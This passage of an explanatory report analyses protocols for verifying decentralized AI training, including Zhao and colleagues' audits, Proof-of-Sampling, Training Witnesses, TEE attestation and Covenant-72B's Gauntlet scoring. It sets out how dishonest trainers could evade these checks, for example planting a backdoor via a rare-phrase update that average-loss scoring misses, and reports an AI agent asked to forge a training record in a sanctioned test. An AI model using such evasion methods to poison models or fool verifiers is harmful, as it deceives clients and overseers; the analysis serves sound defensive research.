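At a false stage, no seed gives the committed result. An honest verifier tries one alternative seed, finds that it fails, and reports the other flag, so honest verifiers split at random between "flag 1" and "flag 2". Zhao and colleagues therefore have five verifiers check the same stages and vote. The trainer passes only if at least three of them agree with the trainer's list. If all five are honest and check a false stage that the trainer has disguised as a flag, they expose the trainer half the time.

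If one verifier helps the trainer, the chance of exposure falls from 1/2 to 5/16, and if two do, to 1/8. Restoring the original protection would take 1.6 times as many audits in the first case and four times as many in the second. Three colluding verifiers can approve anything. The protocol therefore assumes that most verifiers on each panel are honest, as well as that trainers respond to payments. Zhao and colleagues suggest letting verifiers join freely until all five places are full, so an attacker with several accounts could take three of them.

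The protocol can also go wrong without an attacker, because it pays verifiers for agreeing with the majority, whether or not the majority is right. If each verifier expects the others to report "flag 1" at every stage, its best response is to do the same. All five would then earn $11 per stage without checking anything, and an honest trainer would fail. Zhao and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, but not that it is the only one.

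Honest verifiers can also lose money when they find a false stage, because verifiers who are outvoted pay the fine. With the payments in the example, the theorem covers networks in which at most about 3 per cent of trainers cheat.

*It Takes Two* (2024), by three of the same researchers, acknowledges that simple flags work on lazy verifiers, but that strategic or malicious ones require higher-level verifiers or a committee vote. *SEDULity* (Cao, Doger and Ulukus, 2025) adapts the flags so that other verifiers recheck a stage if the first verifier's report does not match the flag the trainer later reveals. A referee like Verde's could also settle the dispute by recomputing one operation, as long as every machine gives identical results. The network would then not need an honest majority to decide who was right.

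Another approach is to make verifiers show their work. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a system that checks the output of language models, requires each verifier to commit to the intermediate results of its own calculation and then reveal a random sample of them.

### What the experiments measured

Zhao and colleagues tested the protocol on two small image-recognition networks, one trained on CIFAR and one on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each run had 1,000 one-epoch stages, a fifth of which had flags. The fee was twice the cost of training, and trainers put up no stake.

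Trainers who submitted existing models, stolen models, random data or the results of altered training failed verification every time, because every stage was wrong. Those who faked only part of the run sometimes passed. When there was no race, honest training was the most profitable choice even if the verifiers checked only one stage. With at least ten stages, trainers lost money unless they did at least 90 per cent of the work honestly.

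With 50 stages, each verifier took 171 seconds to check an honest run that had taken 2,782 seconds to train, or 6.1 per cent of the training time. The total for all five verifiers is about 31 per cent. The client would pay more than that share of the training cost, because the rewards have to exceed the verifiers' costs. At the recommended $11 per flag, the five verifiers would earn about $550 for checking a run that costs $1,000 to train.

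The formula in Zhao and colleagues' proof gives an upper limit on how often a cheater passes 50 audits. The limit is 8 per cent for a trainer who fakes 100 of the 1,000 stages, 78 per cent for one who fakes ten, and 97.5 per cent for one who fakes a single stage.

A second calculation covered the case without flags, where verifiers only vote on whether a run is honest. If every trainer was honest, a verifier did best by checking nothing. Even when many trainers cheated by faking a tenth of their stages, 20 to 30 checks caught most of the cheaters, so a verifier had little reason to complete all 50.

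### Proof-of-Sampling

In *Proof of Sampling*, Zhang and Wang (2024) avoid the verifier's dilemma by having the checking server submit its own answer instead of judging another server's. Their protocol is for running trained models. A user sends a question to one server, and with a small probability p the protocol chooses a second server to answer it too. If the answers match, both servers get paid. If they differ, the network's nodes vote on who cheated, and a two-thirds majority decides who loses their stake. Hyperbolic (2024), the company behind the protocol, explains that each server sends its answer directly to the user, so the second cannot copy the first. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) had already proposed replacing Truebit's jackpots with several solvers who must each submit a solution.

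Zhao and colleagues list Proof-of-Sampling among the systems that suffer from the verifier's dilemma. But their impossibility theorem covers only verifiers who report "pass" or "fail", and a lazy server cannot produce the right answer without doing the computation.

Let C be the cost of an answer and r the largest share of the servers that can collude. Zhang and Wang show that honesty pays if

p > C/((1 − r)(R + S)).

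This is the earlier deterrence formula, with C as the saving from cheating and an added factor of 1 − r because the second server may be colluding with the first. In the paper's example, the fee is 1.2 times the cost of an answer, the stake is 150 times that cost, and a tenth of the servers collude. Repeating 0.735 per cent of the questions is then enough to deter cheating. For comparison, the paper calculates that 0.98 per cent of answers would be undetected frauds in a system that relies on volunteers to challenge wrong answers.

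A stake of 150 times the cost is $1.50 for an answer that costs a cent, but $15 million for a $100,000 training run. Checking whole runs is also a poor way to catch lazy trainers. Repeating one run in 100 takes about as much computation as replaying a random 1 per cent of the steps in every run, and either method has a 1 per cent chance of catching a single altered step. But if a trainer fakes 500 of 100,000 steps, replaying steps in every run has a 99 per cent chance of catching them, while repeating one run in 100 still has only a 1 per cent chance.

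Zhang and Wang assume that the answers of two servers that are not colluding will match only if both are honest. But one fraud they want to prevent is a server secretly using Llama2-13B instead of the larger Llama2-70B. If two servers did this independently, with the same seed and software that gives identical results, their wrong answers would match. The proof that honesty is the only equilibrium therefore does not cover cheaters who independently take the same shortcut. The protocol also needs enough honest nodes to settle disputes correctly.

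### Money the protocol does not count

All these analyses compare costs, fees and fines that the protocol can measure. Teutsch and Reitwießner acknowledge that no penalty can deter every attempt to get a false result accepted, because the system cannot measure what that result is worth to someone outside it.

Making the stake large enough for such cases is expensive. Zhao and colleagues note that an infinite fine would solve the problem but would require the trainer to deposit an infinite amount. At 5 per cent annual interest, locking up $104,940 for a month costs about $440, more than seven times the $60 fee in the earlier example. Even the $4,940 stake would cost about $21 a month, twice the $10 that the trainer earns from honest work. Letting the trainer use one stake for several jobs would reduce this cost, but the trainer could then cheat on all of them and lose the stake only once.

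An attacker can bribe verifiers as well as the trainer. In Zhao and colleagues' protocol, three verifiers who back a false stage form the majority, so they earn a reward for their report. The bribe has to cover a fine only if someone later checks the stage and the network penalises the verifiers.

The incentives are weaker still if trainers can easily create new identities. A trainer with no stake who fails an audit loses the fee and the cost of the computation, but can return under another name. The seed depends partly on the trainer's identity, so an attacker could also create many identities and choose the one with the most useful seed.

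False identities can also drive verifiers away. To stop one party from claiming several shares of a jackpot, Truebit halves the total payout for each additional challenger. Teutsch and Reitwießner describe an attacker who finds a planted error and challenges it a hundred times, which reduces the jackpot to almost nothing. Honest verifiers leave because checking no longer pays, and the attacker then submits a false result. As a defence, they recommend that verifiers keep choosing tasks at random. They calculate that this gives an over 99 per cent chance of detecting a false result, provided that the tax supports six verifiers per task and the attacker holds no more than a sixth of the deposits.

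Stakes are often in a network's own token, whose price can collapse. According to Coinspeaker's *TRU Price Crash* (2026), an attacker exploited a pricing error in a five-year-old Truebit contract and drained $26.4 million. Truebit's token fell from about $0.16 to near zero within minutes, and was trading at about $0.034 when the article appeared. At that price, a stake worth $4,940 before the crash would be worth about $1,050. With a fee of $60 and a 1 per cent chance of detection, cheating would cost a trainer about $11 on average and save it $50.

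### The reply on irrational attackers

In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues concede that some trainers may gain from a corrupted model and accept the loss of the fee. They argue that the audits still limit how many stages such a saboteur can corrupt. If more than (2T/α) ln(1/ε) of the T stages are false and a verifier checks α of them, the trainer passes with probability at most ε.

In the researchers' experiments, with 50 audits of 1,000 stages, a trainer with more than 184 false stages would pass at most 1 per cent of the time. Lowering that threshold from 184 false stages to 18 would require each verifier to check half the run. The researchers argue that a model that passes is effectively correct if corrupting a few stages cannot do much damage.

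To make that more likely, Zhao and colleagues propose looking for unusually large changes in the weights. The trainer would publish a compressed version of each checkpoint. The verifier would use these to estimate how far the weights moved in each stage, and would check the largest movements first. A hash of the finished log would determine the compression method, so the trainer could not prepare for it. They leave the details and testing to future work.

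Jia and colleagues used the same idea when they replayed the largest updates, and Fang and colleagues showed how a forger could exploit it. The size of an update is also weak evidence of its purpose. A few poisoned examples may be enough to insert a backdoor, so a saboteur may not need a large update.

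## Signed records and random replays in Training Witnesses

Zhao and colleagues' audits depend on outside verifiers, who need powerful hardware, download large checkpoints and expect payment. Training Witnesses, a system two researchers developed at Microsoft and published in September 2026, instead has the trainer's own machine replay the sampled steps. A program called the recorder runs alongside the training, selects these steps and signs a record of the results. The client only has to check the record, which the designers did on a single processor core.

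Signed training records predate Training Witnesses. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes a trainer who puts hashes of the data and the training steps into a hash tree and signs its root, so that a verifier can later recompute all or part of the run. With Training Witnesses, the client doesn't have to do this recomputation, but she has to trust a program running on the machine of the company she suspects.

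### What the recorder writes down

Before each update, the recorder notes a sketch of the weights (a short numerical summary), a hash of the optimiser's running averages and a hash of the batch. After the update, it adds a sketch of the new weights and a hash of the new averages. Each entry also contains a hash of the previous entry, so nobody can remove or reorder entries without breaking the chain. The recorder signs each entry with a new key, which it then discards.

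The recorder selects updates to replay by hashing each entry together with a secret that only the recorder holds. In the designers' tests, it replayed 1 per cent of updates. The trainer commits to each result before the selection, so it cannot cheat only on the updates that will not be replayed. In a replay, the recorder restores the earlier weights and runs the declared program on the declared batch. It then compares the new sketch, the optimiser's averages and one randomly chosen weight with those from the original update.

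The replay runs on the same hardware as the original step, which largely avoids the rounding differences that complicate checks between machines. The client needs a tolerance only when she computes the sketch of the finished model on her own computer.

A dishonest trainer could also hide texts inside the training program and train on them regardless of the declared batch. To prevent this, the recorder extracts the compiled program for an update, measures its size and commits to its hash. The client wrote the program, so she can check the hash. If a trainer keeps its program private, the record shows only that the same program ran throughout.

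### Why a hidden change has to alter many weights

The sketch reduces each row of a weight matrix to a few weighted sums. It is faster to compute than a hash of all the weights, and it tolerates small rounding differences.

Suppose a row contains the weights 5, 3, 8 and 2, and the sketch keeps two numbers. The first is the plain sum, 18. The second is the sum of each weight times its position, 5 + 6 + 24 + 8 = 43. Changing one weight alters the plain sum. Adding 1 to the first weight and subtracting 1 from the second preserves the plain sum, but the other number falls to 42. To preserve both, a trainer has to change at least three weights, for example to 6, 1, 9 and 2.

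The real sketch uses random multipliers. If it keeps l numbers per row, any change it misses must alter at least l + 1 weights in that row. This is meant to make checking one randomly chosen weight in a replay more useful, because the more weights a trainer alters, the more likely the recorder is to compare one of them.

In a large model, this adds little protection. Suppose each row has 2,000 weights and the sketch keeps 20 numbers. The trainer can then make a hidden change by altering only 21 weights. In a model with 2.02 billion weights, a randomly chosen weight would be one of those 21 about once in 100 million tries. The 20 sums also constrain only 20 of the 2,000 independent directions in which the row can move, leaving the trainer free to move it in the other 1,980.

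### What the theorems guarantee

Under the completeness theorem, the client accepts the record if the trainer runs the declared program and the recorder works as intended. Soundness covers dishonest trainers and has two parts. The first limits the chance that a record with k or more false updates passes. The second is that a trainer can pass off a model that is not in the record only by breaking the hash function, because the recorder hashes the whole of every checkpoint the trainer releases. The trainer therefore cannot use the gaps in the sketch to alter the model after the run.

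For false updates, the limit is approximately

(1 − pg/N)^k,

where p is the share of updates replayed, g is the fewest weights that a hidden change can alter, and N is the number of weights in the model. With the designers' 1 per cent of replays, their 2.02-billion-weight model and the 21 weights from the example, the guaranteed chance of catching one false update is about 1 in 10 billion.

That is the worst case, where the trainer edits a few weights directly and leaves the optimiser's averages as an honest update would have left them. Training on a different batch normally changes those averages too, and a replay compares them exactly. The table shows these cases separately for the same model and sketch.

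| False update | Guaranteed chance of catching one | Guaranteed chance of catching any of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the sketch or the optimiser's averages | 1% | 99.3% |
| Hidden edit to half of all weights | 0.5% | 92% |
| Hidden edit to 1 per cent of all weights | 0.01% | 5% |
| Hidden edit to 21 weights | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 19 million |

The recorder therefore catches lazy trainers, but a saboteur who needs only one false update escapes at least 99 per cent of the time, with or without a clever edit. That update could swap in a different model, unless the verifier also checks for sudden jumps in the weights, as Jia and colleagues did.

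The proof also assumes that a trainer cannot keep repeating the run until the replays happen to miss its false updates. The verifier allows one attempt per session and treats an abandoned run as a failure. The designers add that starting again would be impractical, because a cheater would need 100 full runs on average to pass. That figure is right only for a trainer with about 460 false updates. A trainer with 100 false updates needs fewer than three runs on average, and a trainer with one false update will almost certainly pass the first time.

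### Tests on models of up to 2 billion weights

The designers trained language models with between 100 million and 2.02 billion weights. At the largest size, on two GPUs, recording and replaying increased training time by at most 19 per cent and memory use by at most 11 per cent. Verde's two reproducible runs add considerably more overhead, but Verde does not depend on a recorder.

Much of the saving comes from starting to copy the optimiser's averages from the GPU to ordinary memory during the forward pass. The recorder waits for the copy to finish only if it has to replay the update. The method works best when the GPUs already spend time exchanging data, because the copying can happen during those exchanges. Some timings cover only 100 million tokens of training, and none shows how the recorder would perform across thousands of GPUs.

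In the detection tests, the designers replaced, added or removed training texts without declaring the changes. When they altered as many texts as earlier research found sufficient to poison a model, the recorder caught the changes almost every time with 1 per cent of updates replayed. This included added texts, which Proof-of-Training-Data often misses.

These tests spread the changed texts evenly over the run, which makes them easier to catch. If 500 undeclared texts appear in 500 different updates, the chance of catching at least one is 99.3 per cent. If the trainer packs them into five large batches, the chance falls to 5 per cent. Concentrating the texts could also make the attack weaker, because later training might undo the effect of texts that the model saw in only five updates.

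The designers also attacked the sketch directly. They tried to change how a model with 100 million weights behaved on one set of short texts while preserving its sketch and its behaviour on another set. Every altered model failed at a tolerance of about one part in 100,000, even when the designers confined the changes to directions that would leave the sketch unchanged in exact arithmetic. Those failures therefore probably came from rounding in the attack, and an attacker who calculated more precisely might avoid them.

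In another test, the designers made random changes to limited parts of the model. The changes that the sketch didn't detect barely affected the model's output and never altered its top predictions. But they measured these effects on only six artificial inputs, which would be unlikely to trigger a backdoor.

### Searching the record for a text

The client can also use the record to check whether a particular passage was in the training data. The recorder slides a fixed-length window along each training text and stores a number for every position. Suppose the text consists of the tokens 3, 1, 4 and 1, the window covers three tokens, and the recorder reads each window as a decimal number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The first window, 314, gives 23, and the second, 141, gives 44. To check whether the passage 1, 4, 1 was in the data, the client computes 44 and finds it in the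 list. In practice, the divisor is far larger, so two different passages rarely share a number.

If the number is missing, the declared data did not contain that passage. Memorisation tests cannot establish this, because a model can train on a text and retain no detectable trace of it. The designers have built a public website that checks records and compares them with known collections of text. It stores the numbers in a Bloom filter, a compact index that sometimes reports a false match but never misses a real one.

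A publisher could use such a search to look for its books, or a researcher could use it to check whether a model had trained on the questions in a test. The search finds only exact matches, because a paraphrase or translation gives different numbers, as does the same sentence split into different tokens. It also cannot detect texts that the trainer added to an update without declaring them, and such an update has only a 1 per cent chance of being replayed.

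The search also does not cover what happened before the record began. A trainer could start from a model that had already learned the forbidden texts. The theorems do not cover this possibility, and the designers rely on the verifier to inspect the starting weights. However, the forgeability results show that these weights may reveal little about the data used to train them.

### A secret on the suspect's own machine

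All these guarantees assume that the recorder is honest. Training Witnesses describes two ways to ensure this, and only the slower one could make the system cryptographically trustless.

In the slower version, a zero-knowledge virtual machine would prove that the recorder ran correctly. If the proof also had to cover the replays, proving 1 per cent of the updates would take about 100 times as much computation as the whole run, based on Verde's estimate that proving takes 10,000 times the original computation. The recorder's secret would also need replacing, because the trainer operates the virtual machine and can see everything inside it. The random choices of which updates to replay would have to come from the client or a public source after each commitment, because a trainer who could predict the replays could cheat between them.

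The fast version, which the designers built and timed, relies on white-box cryptography. This tries to hide a secret key inside a program so that even someone who controls the machine, and can read its memory or pause it at any point, cannot extract the key. The client has to assume that the trainer cannot extract the recorder's key, forge its signatures or alter the program while it runs.

Programs that try to hide a signing key have a poor record. *ECDSA White-Box Implementations* (Barbu, Beullens and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 contest in which programmers submitted 97 programs that hid a key for ECDSA, a widely used signature method. Attackers extracted the key from every one within 35 hours, often with automated tools. The leading designs do not appear to have done much better in the next contest, in 2024. On its scoreboard (WhibOx contest, 2024), the top two design teams were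 also the top two attackers, and their matching scores suggest that each broke the other's best entry.

Barbu and colleagues note that some programs that hid an AES cipher key survived all attacks in 2019. But anyone who can check an AES-based authentication code also holds the key needed to forge one, so a public record needs signatures instead. Programs that hid signing keys were broken in 2021.

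Contest entrants had to publish their source code, which they could scramble, and keep each program within 20 megabytes and three seconds of running time. A recorder without those limits might last longer, but it also has to last much longer, since a large training run takes weeks and a trainer can save copies of the machine's memory to study afterwards. The recorder changes keys at every update, but it derives each key from the previous one, so a trainer who extracts a key and the secret used with it could compute all the later keys.

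A trainer might get the recorder to sign false values without extracting its key. *How Not to Protect Your IP* (2021) points out that a program may still offer no security even if nobody can extract its key, because an attacker can copy the working code and use it as it stands. Misuse of the recorder is a particular concern because it runs in the same Python program as the trainer's code. The recorder checks its functions for tampering before each use and refuses certain operations, but its designers call these protections "best-effort".

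The designers also gave the recorder to Kimi K3, an AI model, and asked it to produce a valid record for a model trained on undeclared data. It had not succeeded after eight hours. That rules out some easy attacks, but one attempt by an AI agent is weak evidence of what a skilled team could do in a month. The designers did not commission a professional security audit, and they do not claim that the white-box program is fully secure. It may be enough for a leaderboard of research models, where cheating brings little reward. The evidence does not justify the client relying on it, because the client's trainer might earn a large bribe by inserting a backdoor.

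### Moving trust to the chip maker

A trusted execution environment could protect the recorder without obfuscation. The processor encrypts the program's memory so that the machine's owner cannot read it. It also measures the program when it loads and signs the measurement with a key that the chip maker has certified. The client can use this signed statement, called an attestation, to check which program is running. She has to trust the chip maker and whoever guards the machine. Since the replays run on a GPU, the GPU needs similar protection, which NVIDIA sells as Confidential Computing.

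In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) summarise an attack on such attestations that they disclosed in October 2025. The attacker needs physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of equipment, compared with an earlier estimate of around $170,000. On fully updated Intel machines, the researchers extracted a key that let them sign false attestations, so programs running without protection passed the standard checks. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own, and extracted secret keys from a protected program on AMD's latest server processors.

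The attack breaks the assumption that nobody tampers with the hardware. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its protections. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and announces no plans for a fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that it cannot update the memory encryption of existing processors. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

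For a client who hires an unknown company, the main problem is physical access, because the company owns the machine. A guarded data centre is much safer, but the post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains that a standard attestation does not show where the machine is. A protected machine in Google's cloud and one in an attacker's basement can produce identical-looking attestations, whereas Microsoft and Amazon add their own signatures. Intel has published a method for any hosting company to vouch for its machines in this way, though the post reports that the necessary tools were not yet available. A separate project, Proof of Cloud, relies on human witnesses to confirm who controls a particular machine. The post's author works at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses this hardware.

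Each of these remedies requires the client to trust another party. The post found that every network that responded publicly to the attacks either already restricted who could run a machine or began to do so afterwards. That is a reasonable defence, but it means the network is no longer permissionless. The client could also run the same job with two hosts and compare the results, but she would again be relying on Verde's assumption that one of them is honest.

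### When the verifier is a regulator

Unlike the client, who ordered the run, a regulator may not know that a run took place. A company could submit a flawless record of a harmless model while training a dangerous one on other machines, and nothing in the record would reveal it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that rules for frontier AI increasingly use total training computation to decide which models need oversight, but depend on companies to report that figure themselves.

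In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find undeclared training runs. Firmware built into AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of part of the weights the chip was working on. Inspectors would collect snapshots from a sample of chips, and the company would have to match each one to a declared run by producing what Shavit calls a training transcript, which contains the run's settings, random seed, data order and intermediate checkpoints. A snapshot that fits no transcript would point to an undeclared run.

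Because a large run occupies many chips, inspectors can detect it with a fairly small sample. If a hidden run used 1,000 of a company's 100,000 chips, a random inspection of 300 would find at least one chip from the run 95 per cent of the time, provided that each chip in the run had saved a snapshot during it. Inspectors can sample only the chips they know about, so a company with a secret stock could avoid the whole system. Shavit therefore also wants governments to monitor the supply of chips.

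The firmware must also resist tampering by the chip's owner. TEE.fail attacked a different part of the hardware, but a company that owns thousands of chips has the same physical access and far more money and time than the TEE.fail attackers. A snapshot must also come from the run in the transcript. Shavit considers repeating whole runs unworkable and instead describes the replays used in Proof-of-Learning, whose proofs researchers had already shown how to forge.

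Fines that deter a hired trainer may not deter a company racing to build a powerful model. If a hidden run is worth $1 billion to the company and inspectors have a 1 per cent chance of finding it, the fine would have to be about $100 billion. Few companies could pay that, and it might not deter a state laboratory. The regulator therefore has to make detection likely, and to be likely to catch a single false update, it has to replay nearly the whole run.

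A regulator, unlike a client, could require the company to install the regulator's sealed machine in the data centre and send it the sampled updates for replay, so that the recorder's secrets never reach hardware the company controls. This is similar to the network-recording devices that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose. For a model the size of the client's, replaying 1,000 updates would mean moving about 96 terabytes of checkpoints within the building, which is manageable over a run lasting weeks. The company's weights would stay on the premises, but the company would have to let a government machine read them.

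## Payment for measured improvement in Covenant-72B

Verde, random audits and Training Witnesses all test whether a trainer ran an agreed program. Covenant-72B instead let participants train more or less as they liked, measured how much each update improved the shared model, and paid them accordingly. Measuring improvement takes so little computation that it is practical even for a model of this size.

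Lidin and colleagues released the model in March 2026 after training it on about 1.1 trillion tokens of data. The run used Bittensor, a blockchain network divided into subnets, each of which pays participants in crypto tokens for one kind of AI work. Anyone could join without approval, but the designers expected each participant, or peer, to have at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, which few people outside data centres have. At least 70 peers contributed at some point, with no more than 20 in any one round. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, thought people would have been pleased to use such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

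Lidin and colleagues describe INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience as limited to approved participants. Both runs were smaller than Covenant-72B. INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion weights and used at most 14 machines with eight GPUs each, and Psyche Consilience has 40 billion weights. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, announced at the launch that anyone could contribute computing power through its platform, so the description may overstate the difference in openness. Still, an organiser who knows the participants can permanently exclude a cheater, while an open network has to rely on checking the updates.

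### A training round over the internet

Every peer starts each round with the same weights, trains them for 30 steps (about 20 minutes), and subtracts the new weights from the old ones. The result is a pseudo-gradient, which the network uses much as a single machine would use a gradient.

At 4 bytes per weight, a pseudo-gradient is 288 gigabytes, far too much to send over an ordinary internet connection every 20 minutes. The peer therefore divides it into blocks of 4,096 numbers, keeps the 64 largest in each block, and rounds each of those to 2 bits. Each number's position in the block takes another 12 bits. This shrinks each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of just over 146, and the whole file to about 2 gigabytes. The peer carries most of what it left out into the next round, so a small change that keeps recurring is eventually sent.

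Peers upload these files to cloud storage, and a validator chooses which ones to use. Every peer then downloads the chosen files, averages them and applies the average to its copy of the model, so all the copies match again. The exchange took 70 seconds per round. In INTELLECT-1, each exchange took 8.3 minutes for a model a seventh of the size, but peers exchanged updates only every 100 steps.

### How Gauntlet scores an update

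The validator chooses updates with a scoring system called Gauntlet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe how it works. The validator takes a random sample D of the training text and computes

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D),

where θ is the current set of weights, Δ is the peer's pseudo-gradient, L is the average loss and β sets the size of the step. A positive score means that the update lowered the loss. The validator takes a smaller step than the real update will, because a single peer's update is noisier than an average of many, and larger steps gave inconsistent rankings.

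Even so, a peer that does the same thing every round gets very different scores from one round to the next, and the validator has time to test only some peers. It therefore uses the scores only to rank the peers it has just tested, and feeds the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. Lidin and colleagues simulated this with three peers. One that trained on 800,000 tokens per round soon outranked one that trained on 400,000. The third, which had fallen three rounds behind, dropped.

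Any peer can see the others' updates as soon as they appear in storage, so a lazy one could copy an update and submit it as its own before the deadline. One party could also register several times and submit the same update under each name. To catch this, Gauntlet assigns each peer its own portion of the training text in every round. The validator calculates one LossScore on the assigned text and another on random text. Because of the brief overfitting that Choi and colleagues observed, an honest peer's update should do better on its assigned text, but a copied update has no such advantage on the copier's text. The validator keeps a running average of the results,

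μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) × sign(assigned score − random score),

where the sign is +1 or −1 and γ determines how slowly old results fade. An honest peer's μ settles above zero, while a copier's stays close to it. Because the sign records only which score is higher, the test does not show how much of the assigned text a peer used.

Each round, a larger group of peers undergoes checks that require less compute. The validator checks whether the update arrived on time and in the right format, and whether the peer's copy of the model still matches its own. In the 2025 design, each weight moved by the learning rate in every round. The validator could therefore estimate how many rounds out of step a peer was by comparing a few of the peer's weights with its own and dividing the average difference by the learning rate. If the learning rate is 0.001 and the average difference is 0.005, the estimate is 5 rounds,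 which is over the limit of 3. Each failed check multiplies μ by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduce it to less than a quarter of its starting value.

A peer's final score is μ times its rating. To divide the payment, the validator subtracts the lowest score from every peer's score and squares the results. The highest-scoring peers' updates are also added to the model, with equal weight.

### One round with three peers

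Suppose peer A trains on its assigned text, peer B copies A's update, and peer C trains on twice as much text as A. The model's loss on a random sample is 2.500, and applying A's update lowers it to 2.496, so A's LossScore is 0.004. B's identical update gets the same score. If γ is 0.9 and μ was previously 0.6 for A, 0 for B and 0.7 for C, the round might end like this.

| Peer | Fall in loss, random text | Fall in loss, assigned text | New μ | New rating | Final score | Share of payment |
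|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.64 | 20 | 12.8 | 28% |
| B | 0.004 | 0.003 | −0.10 | 20 | −2.0 | 0% |
| C | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.73 | 30 | 21.9 | 72% |

B's rating is as good as A's, but its update did slightly worse on its assigned text than on random text, so it earns nothing. In another round it might do slightly better by luck, but over many rounds the two outcomes roughly cancel, which keeps B's μ near zero.

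If the round has room for two updates, the validator picks A's and C's. Suppose A's update and B's copy each have length 4, while C's update has length 10. In a plain average, C's update would contribute 2.5 times as much as A's. Lidin and colleagues therefore scale updates for Covenant-72B relative to the median length, here 4, which shrinks C's update to the same length as A's.

The squaring is meant to make one strong peer more profitable than several weak ones. Lidin and colleagues give the example of someone with ten GPUs, who should use them all to produce a single update. This pays better only if the single peer's score is more than √10, or about 3.2, times what each of ten small peers would get. If it scored only twice as high, it would earn 4 units of payment while the ten small peers together earned 10. Splitting the GPUs would then be more profitable, and it would also give one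 party several places in each round's average.

### Twenty thousand rounds with a smaller model

Lidin and colleagues first tested Gauntlet by having anonymous peers train a model with 1.2 billion weights for 20,000 rounds. Each round used updates from the 15 highest-scoring peers. For comparison, they trained a similar model in the ordinary way, using 15 machines and the standard amount of data. The peer-trained model's loss fell faster during the first half of training, and the two models ended with similar benchmark scores, such as 59.2 and 58.9 per cent on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

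The designers take the faster start as a sign that payment encouraged peers to process more data or improve their settings. That is plausible, but they estimate that the peers used between 100 billion and 200 billion tokens, against 120 billion for the ordinary run, so the comparison does not show that the open run was as efficient. The open run may have lost its lead because Gauntlet rewards an immediate fall in the loss. A peer can often achieve this by lowering its learning rate, even if larger steps would have helped the model more in the long run.

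The validators could test only five peers per round, so at least ten of the 15 updates in each round went into the model without a loss test. If the validators had picked five at random from exactly 15 peers, a given peer would have gone untested for five rounds in a row about 13 per cent of the time, and more often in a larger group. Between tests, a peer kept its place because of its past behaviour.

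Covenant-72B's validator also tests only a subset of submissions. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round and 16.9 updates went into the model. Gauntlet rejected almost a third of submissions, even though the limit on accepted updates was 20. Lidin and colleagues attribute the rejections to failed checks and low-quality or apparently copied work, but don't report how many were rejected for each reason.

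### Why the designers reject exact replay

Lidin and colleagues object that checks like those of Verde and Proof-of-Learning would penalise a peer for improving on the prescribed program, for instance by using more data than the program specifies. They want peers to compete by finding better settings, faster software and better hardware.

These aims conflict less than the objection implies. A peer could choose its own settings and declare them before the round, and a verifier could then replay the work with those settings, as in Proof-of-Learning. The better argument against replay is the amount of data and computation it requires. To repeat one peer's round, a verifier would need the peer's optimiser averages and everything the peer had left out of earlier updates. For Covenant-72B, that comes to 864 gigabytes at 4 bytes per number, which would take more than 17 hours to send at 110 megabits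 per second, the upload speed Lidin and colleagues assume. The verifier would then need eight B200 GPUs for 20 minutes. Gauntlet needs only the 2-gigabyte file that the peer uploads anyway and a few forward passes.

The validator learns much less this way. A good LossScore shows that one update, applied by itself in a small step, lowered the loss on a sample of text. It doesn't show which program the peer ran or what else the peer trained on. A peer could train on pirated books or benchmark questions and score just as well.

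### What an average loss can miss

LossScore is an average, so an update can do serious harm on rare inputs and still score well. Suppose an update lowers the loss by 0.004 on ordinary text but raises it by 5 whenever a particular phrase appears, and that one text in 100,000 contains the phrase. The average improvement is

0.99999 × 0.004 − 0.00001 × 5 ≈ 0.00395.

A peer with this update would outrank an honest one whose update improved the loss by 0.0039. A validator that sampled 1,000 texts would have a 99 per cent chance of seeing no example of the phrase. Sampling more would barely help, because the update would still score 0.00395 on the entire dataset. An attacker planting a backdoor could use a phrase that appears nowhere in the dataset, and the harm would then have no effect on the score.

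Comparing results on assigned and random text does not catch this sabotage either, because a saboteur can train on its assigned text like everyone else. Later rounds might partly undo the change, but no one is looking for it. An honest peer could also earn a reward for an update that makes the model slightly better at common web text but much worse at a rare language, if the validator's sample contained little of that language.

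Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may miss some malicious behaviour, and that a single bad update, such as one so large that it overwhelms all the others, can do damage before the validator excludes the peer that sent it. To limit this, the 1.2-billion-weight run scaled every update to the same length and used only the sign of the total for each weight, so no weight could move further than the learning rate in one round. They report that equalising the lengths greatly reduced the effect of faulty and malicious peers, but give no figures.

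An update of limited length can still point in any direction. In a round with 20 equally weighted contributors, one party with eight places supplies 40 per cent of the average update. With 11 places, it would also determine the median length. The threat of losing payment would not deter a saboteur.

### Who the peers still have to trust

In the 2025 design, several validators score the peers. Each puts up a stake in Bittensor's token, TAO, and the blockchain combines their scores using a median weighted by stake, so validators with a minority of the stake cannot dictate the payments. But the validator with the largest stake also publishes the list of peers whose updates go into the model and supplies the checkpoints from which new peers start. If dishonest, it could admit an accomplice's updates or exclude a rival's. Other people on the network can download the updates and recompute the scores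 if they have the hardware, but they would notice the problem only after peers had begun to apply the update. Lidin and colleagues say that later versions could share out these powers. The report on Covenant-72B still describes a single validator making the selection.

Every update passes through a cloud storage provider, which for Covenant-72B was Cloudflare. An outage there would stop the run. The provider's time stamps also help determine whether an update met the deadline.

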